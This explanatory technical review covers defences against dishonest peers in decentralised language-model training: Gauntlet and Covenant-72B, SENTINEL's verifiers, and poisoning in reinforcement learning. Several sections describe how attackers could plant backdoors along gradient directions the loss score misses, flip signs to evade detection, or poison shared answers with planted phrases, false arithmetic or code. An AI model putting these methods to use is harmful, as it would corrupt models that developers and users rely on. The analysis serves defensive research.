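The validator multiplies μ by the LossRating to get each peer's overall score. It then subtracts the lowest score in the group from every score, squares the differences and pays each peer in proportion to its result.

Squaring discourages people from splitting their hardware among many identities, which is called a Sybil attack. Suppose a peer's score above the minimum grows in proportion to its computing power. Someone with ten GPUs could register one peer with a score of 10 or ten peers with a score of 1 each. The single peer would get 10² = 100 shares of the reward, while the ten would get ten shares between them. Squaring makes the attack unprofitable but doesn't stop a saboteur willing to pay for it.

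Only the G peers with the highest scores contribute to the model, each with a weight of 1/G. The others still receive some reward, so they have a reason to stay and can quickly replace a top peer that fails.

Verde guards against dishonest work by checking that a worker did exactly the prescribed calculation. Gauntlet instead lets peers change the calculation, and those who find a better way to train earn more.

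### The run with 1.2 billion weights

Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion weights for 20,000 rounds. Anyone could join without approval. In each round, the model learned from the top 15 peers, and the validator could test how five peers' submissions affected the loss.

After the same number of rounds, the model scored within 0.5 percentage points of a conventionally trained one on three standard tests. Its loss fell faster per round in the first half of the run. The conventional model trained on 120 billion tokens, but Lidin and colleagues could only estimate that theirs had used between 100 and 200 billion. Peers could process as much text as they liked within the time limit, so the comparison doesn't measure how efficiently the models learned.

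The validator tests five peers per round. If only 15 peers take part, it tests each of them in one round out of three, and less often if there are more. A trusted peer that turns malicious can therefore send two bad updates on average before its first loss test, and that test alone may not lower its score enough to remove it from the top 15. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that one bad submission can enter the model before the peer loses its place.

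To limit the damage, they scaled all submissions to the same length before averaging, so that a peer couldn't dominate the average by multiplying its pseudo-gradient by a million. The loss test wouldn't detect this, because in this run it used only the sign of each entry, which the multiplication doesn't change.

Submissions of equal length can still influence individual weights unequally. Ignoring compression, if a peer concentrates its whole length on 0.5% of the weights, its entries there are about 14 times as large as typical honest ones, enough to match the other 14 peers combined on those weights, even if they all agree.

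Lidin and colleagues also simulated a baseline peer, a peer that processed twice as much text, and a peer that was three rounds behind. The ratings soon separated them in the right order. This supports using rankings, but none of the three was trying to deceive the validator.

### Compressing the updates for Covenant-72B

For Covenant-72B, Gauntlet chose the contributors and a method called SparseLoCo compressed their pseudo-gradients. The run began in September 2025 and trained the model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Lidin and colleagues published the results in March 2026.

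SparseLoCo divides a pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 entries and sends only the 64 largest in each block. It stores each value in 2 bits and its position in the block in 12 bits, since 2¹² = 4,096. A block therefore takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 131,072 at 32-bit precision, which is 146 times less.

A peer keeps 95% of the value of each entry it doesn't send and adds it to the next pseudo-gradient. Suppose an entry is 0.1 in every round and has to exceed 0.3 to be among the 64 largest. The accumulated value is 0.1, then 0.195, then 0.285, and the peer sends it in the fourth round, when it reaches 0.371. In one comparison in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), with 2 billion weights and 16 workers, SparseLoCo did better than DiLoCo while sending 6.25% of the entries. Covenant-72B sent 1.6% of them.

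Peers trained for 20 minutes per round and then spent an average of 70 seconds on communication, so compute utilisation was 20/(20 + 1.17), or 94.5%. INTELLECT-1 took about eight minutes per exchange for a model a seventh of the size, though it communicated less often.

The 70 seconds don't fit the connection speeds that Lidin and colleagues state, which are at most 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. At those speeds, uploading a compressed pseudo-gradient of about 2 GB takes 143 seconds, and downloading 19 others takes about ten minutes. The figures would roughly fit if the limits were in megabytes per second, which is eight times faster and well beyond most home connections.

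### Who took part, and whose work counted

At least 70 different peers contributed to Covenant-72B. On average, 24.4 were active at a time and training used the work of 16.9 of them, leaving out about 31%.

The run accepted at most 20 submissions per round and deliberately kept more peers active than it needed, so the share of submissions left out isn't the rate at which Gauntlet caught bad work. Peers sent an average of 24.4 submissions per round, so at least 4.4 of them, or 18%, had to be left out even if all were good. At most 3.1 per round, or 13%, were left out while there was still room. These may have been late, out of sync, poor or dishonest, and the published figures don't separate the reasons.

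Whatever the reason, the unused work is overhead. If all peers had similar machines, only about 65% of their time (0.69 × 0.945) went into training that reached the model. The loss tests probably added little overhead. Each peer processed about 11.8 million tokens per round. Measuring the loss on 100,000 assigned and 100,000 random tokens, before and after applying a peer's update, would take about 1% as much computation as the peer's own training.

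The learning rate was supposed to fall steadily, but the run had fewer peers than planned and needed more steps to get through the text, so the team held the rate constant for 13,500 steps. When the loss later stopped improving, the team reduced the size of the shared update by 35%.

The final model did about as well as conventionally trained models of similar size. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on almost twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6% to Llama's 84.3%. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, writes that the model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024. Because the models differ in data and training methods, we can't tell from these scores how much bad or missing submissions slowed learning. Measuring that would require a second run with the same settings and only honest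 peers.

### What a good score leaves open

Peers who are paid according to a score have a reason to improve the score itself. This can help the run, for instance when they process more text. But LossScore measures only the immediate fall in loss, and some changes lower the loss now but slow later progress. For example, reducing the learning rate too early suppresses noise at once but makes all later steps smaller. Lidin and colleagues mention that peers may have tuned their settings to improve the loss immediately, but regard this as a success of the incentives.

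The rewards were also hard to balance. According to TAO Daily's *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap*, the price of the tokens and the cost of the GPUs left participants in the 72-billion-weight run little room to optimise. The team responded by planning competitions for new training methods.

A more serious gap is that LossScore can miss sabotage that doesn't affect the current loss. For a small step, the score is roughly β times the inner product of the true gradient and the submission, so any part of a submission perpendicular to the gradient barely changes it. A model with billions of weights has billions of such directions, and an attacker can add a change along one of them to otherwise honest work. Over many rounds, this could plant a backdoor like those that got past the robust rules.

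Covenant-72B scaled submissions according to their median length, which limits how much an attacker can add in one round. With 17 contributors, one attacker supplies about 6% of the total length and four supply about 24%. Attackers can keep adding to the same hidden change for as long as their honest work earns them a place among the contributors.

The 72-billion-weight run shows that Gauntlet can coordinate paid strangers well enough to produce a competent model. But neither the 2025 paper nor the Covenant-72B report describes a controlled attack, so it is still unknown how many attackers Gauntlet can withstand.

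### A trusted validator and expensive peers

Bittensor lets several validators score the peers and combines their results. Validators must deposit tokens, which they can lose for dishonest or faulty behaviour. But in the 1.2-billion-weight run, the validator with the largest deposit also published the official copy of the model and the list of top peers. A dishonest validator in that position could have listed accomplices as top peers or distributed altered weights. Lidin and colleagues kept this arrangement for simplicity and say later versions could decentralise it.

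An honest validator can also cause problems. *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report by Covenant AI, the company behind the run, explains that the model's size made the validator unstable, partly by causing it to run out of memory. This instability could put peers out of sync with the shared model. The company improved the software and revised the rewards while training continued.

Each peer needed eight B200 GPUs, which kept out almost all private individuals and left the run open mainly to companies and well-funded participants. This requirement also made Sybil attacks expensive, since an attacker would have needed about 32 of these GPUs to hold four of 17 places, unless they found a way to pass off copied work.

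### What became of the project

Covenant AI left Bittensor on 9 April 2026, a month after publishing its results. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the network in practice. Dare said that Steeves had suspended token payments to Covenant AI's subnets and pressured the company by selling tokens. Steeves also co-wrote the Gauntlet paper.

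Steeves denied having the power to suspend payments. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he says he sold some tokens because the subnets were not running, and that this affected payments just as anyone else's sales would. He did not respond to the broader charge that he controls the network. Dare said the team would continue elsewhere, but it appears not to have published another training run since.

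Steeves replaced Gauntlet's subnet with a contest called Teutonic. Each participant now trains a complete model, starting from the current best, and submits it as a challenger instead of contributing to a shared update. The validator compares the two models' losses on the same texts and estimates the uncertainty in the difference. The challenger wins only if a cautious estimate of its advantage exceeds 0.0015. TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live* reports that the current winner receives all of the subnet's rewards.

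The first large contest ran from 2 June to 10 August 2026. According to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, 203 of 2,163 challengers won. The 191st winner was the best overall, although each of the 12 after it beat its predecessor on loss. Teutonic-I, which has 8.6 billion weights, averaged 62.3% on 11 tests, compared with 57.6% for Covenant-72B. Participants chose their own training data, which dendriteholdings doesn't identify, so the gain may come largely from better data.

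Testing whole models with a statistical threshold makes it harder to win by luck. But more than 90% of the challengers' models were discarded. A single participant also now controls every weight of the winning model, which makes a backdoor easier to hide. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) had already criticised an earlier Bittensor subnet for giving everything to the winner, because this encouraged participants to keep good models to themselves.

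## Bad submissions that are not weight gradients

Robust averaging works on weight gradients because all honest workers are estimating the same numbers. In a pipeline, a worker instead sends activations to the next stage, and sends the previous stage the gradients of the loss with respect to the activations it received. In some reinforcement learning runs, workers share the answers they have generated. The median and Krum don't apply in either case, because there is no single correct value to estimate.

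Suppose three workers in the same stage process three different texts, and the correct value of one activation is 2 for the first text, −1 for the second and 5 for the third. The median is 2. If the stage passed on 2 for every text, the second and third texts would get the wrong value even though all the workers were honest.

Errors in a pipeline also spread. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a corrupted activation changes the input of every later layer and, through the backward pass, the weight gradients of earlier layers. A corrupted activation gradient affects only the earlier layers.

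Applying a robust rule to the weight gradients within each stage isn't enough, because honest workers compute wrong gradients from corrupted inputs. Suppose an eighth of the workers in every stage are bad and texts take random paths. After five stages, (7/8)⁵, or 51%, of the texts have passed only through honest workers, and after 13 stages, only 18% have. Most gradients in the next stage are then wrong, even though seven eighths of its workers are honest.

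### Repeating the previous stage's work

In *Position*, Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models on pipelines of six machines and had one stage corrupt what it sent. In the more severe of two settings, corrupted activations raised a 1.5-billion-weight model's perplexity on scientific abstracts from 35 to 843. An early proposal for defending against such corruption was to have each worker check the one before it.

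In one defence, each worker also holds a copy of the previous stage's layers. It receives the previous worker's input and output, repeats the calculation and compares the results. The previous worker could invent an input that fits its false output, so the checker also gets that input from the stage that produced it. A mismatch means that either the checker or the worker it checked is bad, but the server can't tell which. This trusted server therefore skips both stages for that batch.

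Lu and colleagues argue that this detects every corruption by a single bad stage, but they didn't test detection separately. The argument also holds only if honest machines get matching results, which is difficult when GPUs round differently. In another test on the same abstracts, the attacked model's perplexity was 185 without the defence and 19 with it. The defended model did better than the 35 reached without any attack, probably because the unattacked model had overfitted and skipping layers reduced overfitting. The test therefore gives little indication of how the defence would affect pretraining.

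Repeating every stage roughly doubles the computation. Dolatabadi and colleagues calculate that such a scheme would have half the throughput of their own method, but they did not measure it.

### How SENTINEL works

SENTINEL, which Pluralis published in March 2026, checks whether a worker's output looks normal without repeating the calculation. It places trusted verifiers between the stages, and all activations and activation gradients pass through them. In systems like the one used to train Pluralis-8B, the trainers that route texts could serve as verifiers. The Pluralis-8B run started two months after SENTINEL was published but didn't use this protection, and the run's admission checks covered workers' software but not their results. The newer version of Agora sends activations directly between workers, so it would need separate verifiers.

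The method has five steps:

1. During a warm-up period, only honest workers take part. For each boundary between stages, the verifier keeps a running average of the workers' mean activations, using the same formula as worker momentum, in which β is the weight of the past. It keeps another for activation gradients. The main tests used β = 0.9 and β = 0.8 respectively.
2. The verifier then measures how far each new submission is from the running average. It uses four measures: the average absolute difference, the squared distance after putting both on the same scale, the share of entries with the opposite sign, and the difference between the distributions of values along random directions.
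3. It compares each distance with recent honest ones. If their quartiles are q₁, q₂ and q₃, it flags a distance Γ when |Γ − q₂| ≥ k·(q₃ − q₁). With quartiles of 0.46, 0.50 and 0.54 and k = 1.5, it flags anything up to 0.38 or from 0.62 upwards. The verifier adjusts k to keep false alarms near a chosen rate. One abnormal measure is enough for a flag.
4. The verifier leaves flagged submissions out of the running average and warns the other verifiers, so that they don't blame honest workers for errors they received. On the backward pass, it replaces the affected gradients with the stored average.
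5. Each flag counts as a violation, and the fifth leads to a ban. A hundred clean steps in a row cancel one violation, while a deviation 100 times over the threshold brings an immediate ban.

If more than half of a stage's workers look abnormal at once, the verifier treats this as a change in the data and ignores the flags. This protects honest workers when the texts shift suddenly, but it requires most workers in each stage to be honest.

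### What the convergence theorem covers

Dolatabadi and colleagues give a bound on the average squared length of the gradient after T steps. It has the form

A/T + B·ζ² + C·σ²,

where A, B and C are constants, σ² is the variance of the ordinary noise, and ζ is the largest gradient error that undetected workers can cause. The first term vanishes with longer training, but the other two remain. The theorem sets ζ = γGτ/(L(1 + γ)). Here γ is the share of bad workers in a stage, τ is the detection threshold, L limits how fast the measured distance changes with the submission, and G limits how much later layers amplify an error. If each of ten later stages can amplify an error by half, G includes a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

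The theorem assumes a smooth loss, limited amplification in each stage and a fixed threshold. It also assumes that fewer than half of the workers in every stage are bad. It covers gradient descent with momentum, but the experiments used AdamW and moving thresholds.

The proof is also incomplete, because it shows only that errors below a certain size escape detection, while the theorem depends on larger errors being caught. Suppose the running average is 0 and an honest worker would send 3. A bad worker that sends −3 makes an error of 6 but is no further from the average than the honest worker. In the experiments, SENTINEL caught none of the workers that reversed the signs of activation gradients.

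A second result concerns the honest majority. If the operator assigns workers at random to p stages of d workers each, every stage has an honest majority with probability at least 1 − ε as long as the total number of bad workers is at most

pd/2 − p·√((d/2)·ln(p/ε)).

For 16 stages of 100 workers and ε = 5%, the formula allows 528 bad workers among 1,600. For 16 stages of eight workers, the size of the main experiments, it gives a negative number, so the result provides no guarantee.

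### Detection rates and false alarms

The main experiments trained a model of 0.6 billion weights for 5,000 steps with 128 simulated workers. A quarter of the workers in each attacked stage were bad, and a quarter of those bad workers attacked at any one time. The workers running the first layer and the last two layers were always honest. The table shows results on one set of web texts.

| What the bad workers sent | Bad workers caught | Final loss without SENTINEL | Final loss with SENTINEL |
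|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | – | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Random activations | 100% | 7.78 | 3.83 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 7.68 | 3.84 |
| Activations with added noise | 92% | 3.89 | 3.83 |
| Activation gradients from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 10.16 | 3.83 |
| Activation gradients with subtle noise | 79% | 4.18 | 3.94 |
| Activation gradients with 1% of signs flipped | 0% | 3.98 | 3.99 |

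SENTINEL stopped all the attacks that would have ruined training, usually within about seven steps. Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude that undetected attacks do little harm. The last row only partly supports this, because it shows a loss 0.17 higher, which means a perplexity about 19% higher.

The largest model had 4 billion weights and was trained by 176 workers. In the attacked stages, three of every eight workers were bad. SENTINEL caught 68.6% of the attackers, and 5.1% of the workers it flagged were honest. The final loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack. This run used about 0.5 billion tokens, a thousandth of what Pluralis-8B processed, so it tested only the beginning of training.

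False alarms were more common in 30,000-step runs of the 0.6-billion-weight model, where between 11% and 24% of the flagged workers were honest, though the loss stayed within about 0.01 of attack-free training. With a 1.2-billion-weight model, outdated activations led SENTINEL to flag more honest workers than bad ones, and it missed every worker that added noise. These tests used little tuning, which suggests that the thresholds don't transfer automatically to a new model.

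Detection was harder when bad workers coordinated, and false alarms increased sharply when more than about 60% of them attacked at the same time. SENTINEL still caught all the attackers in a test where they knew the method and kept their own running averages. But that attack did its damage quickly, raising the loss to about 7.8 without verification, so the test gives little evidence that SENTINEL would catch a knowledgeable attacker who settles for slower damage.

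A more realistic test used 128 separate cloud machines and 32 trainers, and sent texts along random paths through the machines. SENTINEL caught 75% of the attackers when they corrupted only gradients and 67% when they also corrupted activations. It raised no false alarms, and training proceeded normally. Random routing adds a danger, because one undetected attacker can reach every trainer and distort all their running averages. The trainers may then flag the honest workers in the attacker's stage.

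The verifiers need no GPUs. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that each one costs 15 cents an hour, compared with $1.21 for a GPU worker. At those prices, 32 verifiers add about 3% to the cost of 128 workers, or nothing if the run's budget already covers trainers.

SENTINEL is meant to stop attacks that disrupt training, and leaves backdoors to other defences. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) show in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* that one bad middle stage can plant a backdoor without controlling the data or the rest of the model. Their trigger word reduced the share of aligned answers from 80% to 6%, and the attack still worked in 60% of cases after further safety training.

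### Poisoned answers in reinforcement learning

Workers that share generated answers exchange far less data than workers that share gradients. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common method, the model writes several answers to each problem, and a program rewards each one, usually by checking its format and final result. Each answer gets an advantage, (r − μ)/s, where r is its reward and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If three of 12 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

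Training applies this one number to every token in the answer. If a correct answer also contains something harmful or irrelevant, the model learns that too. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) used this weakness to poison honest workers' models. Comparing the honest workers' gradients wouldn't reveal the attack, because those workers all train on the same poisoned answers.

In the main tests, one of four workers was malicious and the models had 1.5 billion weights. Within 50 iterations, up to 100% of the answers from honest workers' models showed the planted behaviour. An irrelevant phrase spread to almost all answers, false arithmetic to about 90% of the relevant ones, and unwanted code to more than half. A fourth attack more than doubled the length of answers without making them wrong. Blagoev and colleagues tried hiding the correct results from workers in two of the attacks.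 This prevented neither, because attackers could usually work out the results with the model.

How a run distributes problems affects how vulnerable it is to attack. When each worker chose its own problems, an attacker wrote every answer in a group, and the attack still worked with a small share of malicious workers. When all workers answered the same problems, honest answers diluted the attacker's, and attacks failed when the malicious share was very small.

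### Checking token probabilities

If all workers hold the same model, each can check whether that model could plausibly have written a given answer. In the tests, honest workers always chose each token from the model's 50 most likely ones, so the check rejected any answer containing a token outside that list. The check needs only one pass through the model because the text already exists.

This stopped the planted phrase and the unwanted code. It didn't stop the overlong answers, because the model itself had written them, or the false arithmetic, because a wrong digit is often among the 50 most likely tokens. Gensyn's *Hail to the Thief*, a blog post from the company where two of the paper's authors work, reports a detection rate of about 20% for the altered equations.

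Repeating the generation exactly would be a stricter check. It requires identical models, a known random seed and software such as RepOps that makes different GPUs produce the same result. If a worker also had to use an assigned seed, it couldn't generate many answers and submit the most harmful one. Blagoev and colleagues proposed exact repetition but didn't test it.

Other systems verify which version of the model a worker used. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a decentralised reinforcement learning run, typically rejected answers from outdated versions. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes validators that compare short summaries of the model's internal values for each token, allowing for hardware differences. Such a summary shows that the right model processed the text, but a worker could still write the text by hand and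 run it through that model.

### Using another model as judge

The other defence also works when workers have different models. A separate model with 14 billion weights reads each answer, writes a critique and accepts or rejects it. Rejected answers get a reward of zero.

The judge stopped the planted phrase. False arithmetic spread until about iteration 50, and then the honest models unlearned it. The overlong answers got through again, and Blagoev and colleagues recommend a length limit suited to the task. The paper reports that the judge prevented the code attack, but Gensyn writes that it didn't use the judge successfully on code.

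The following acceptance rates come from a separate test on maths answers.

| Judge | False arithmetic | Planted phrase | Good honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion weights | 1.5% | 3.8% | 74.8% |
| 14 billion weights, no written critique | 19.4% | 86% | 95% |
| 7 billion weights | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| 32 billion weights | 1.2% | 37% | 96% |

The judge used in the training tests rejected a quarter of the good answers. The largest judge accepted nearly all the good answers but missed more than a third of the planted phrases, often because it didn't treat the phrases as irrelevant. Reading an answer with a 14-billion-weight judge takes about nine times as much computation as writing it with a 1.5-billion-weight model, and writing the critique takes more.

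The models in training couldn't serve as their own judges. Training rewarded them for correct answers but not for rejecting bad ones, and they eventually accepted everything. None of the tests included an attacker who tried to deceive the judge.

### Which defences carry over

Past behaviour is useful in pipelines, as it is in robust averaging. When Dolatabadi and colleagues compared outdated activations with the current average alone, 77% of the workers they flagged were honest and the loss rose to 6.25. When they used the running average, they flagged no honest workers and the loss was 3.83. A history of activations doesn't help with generated answers, but a run's organisers could still count each worker's rejected answers and ban repeat offenders.

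Random spot checks work better for generated answers than for activations. *VeriLLM* (2025) describes sampled checks of language-model output that add about 1% to the computation and tolerate rounding differences. A run can hold answers back until a check is complete, but the next pipeline stage needs its activations immediately. Some attacks on activations do serious damage within a few steps, before occasional checks are likely to catch them, so a pipeline that uses spot checks also needs a faster test.

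Trusted tests also work on submissions that are not weight gradients, but they detect only problems in what they check. INTELLECT-2 scored answers by using maths checkers and running code against tests. *Hail to the Thief* shows that an answer can pass such a test and still teach the model something harmful. The judge also checks the reasoning, but it rejects some good answers.

The median and Krum can't be used to choose between activations from different texts or between written answers. They can still combine the weight gradients of workers that hold the same layers, a step that SENTINEL doesn't check. Dolatabadi and colleagues trained the 0.6-billion-weight model under mixed attacks, using SENTINEL together with a robust rule. The final loss was 3.87 with Krum and 3.88 with Bulyan, compared with 3.83 for SENTINEL with plain averaging. The attackers corrupted only what passed between stages,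 so this test measured how much the robust rules raised the loss, but not how much protection they add.
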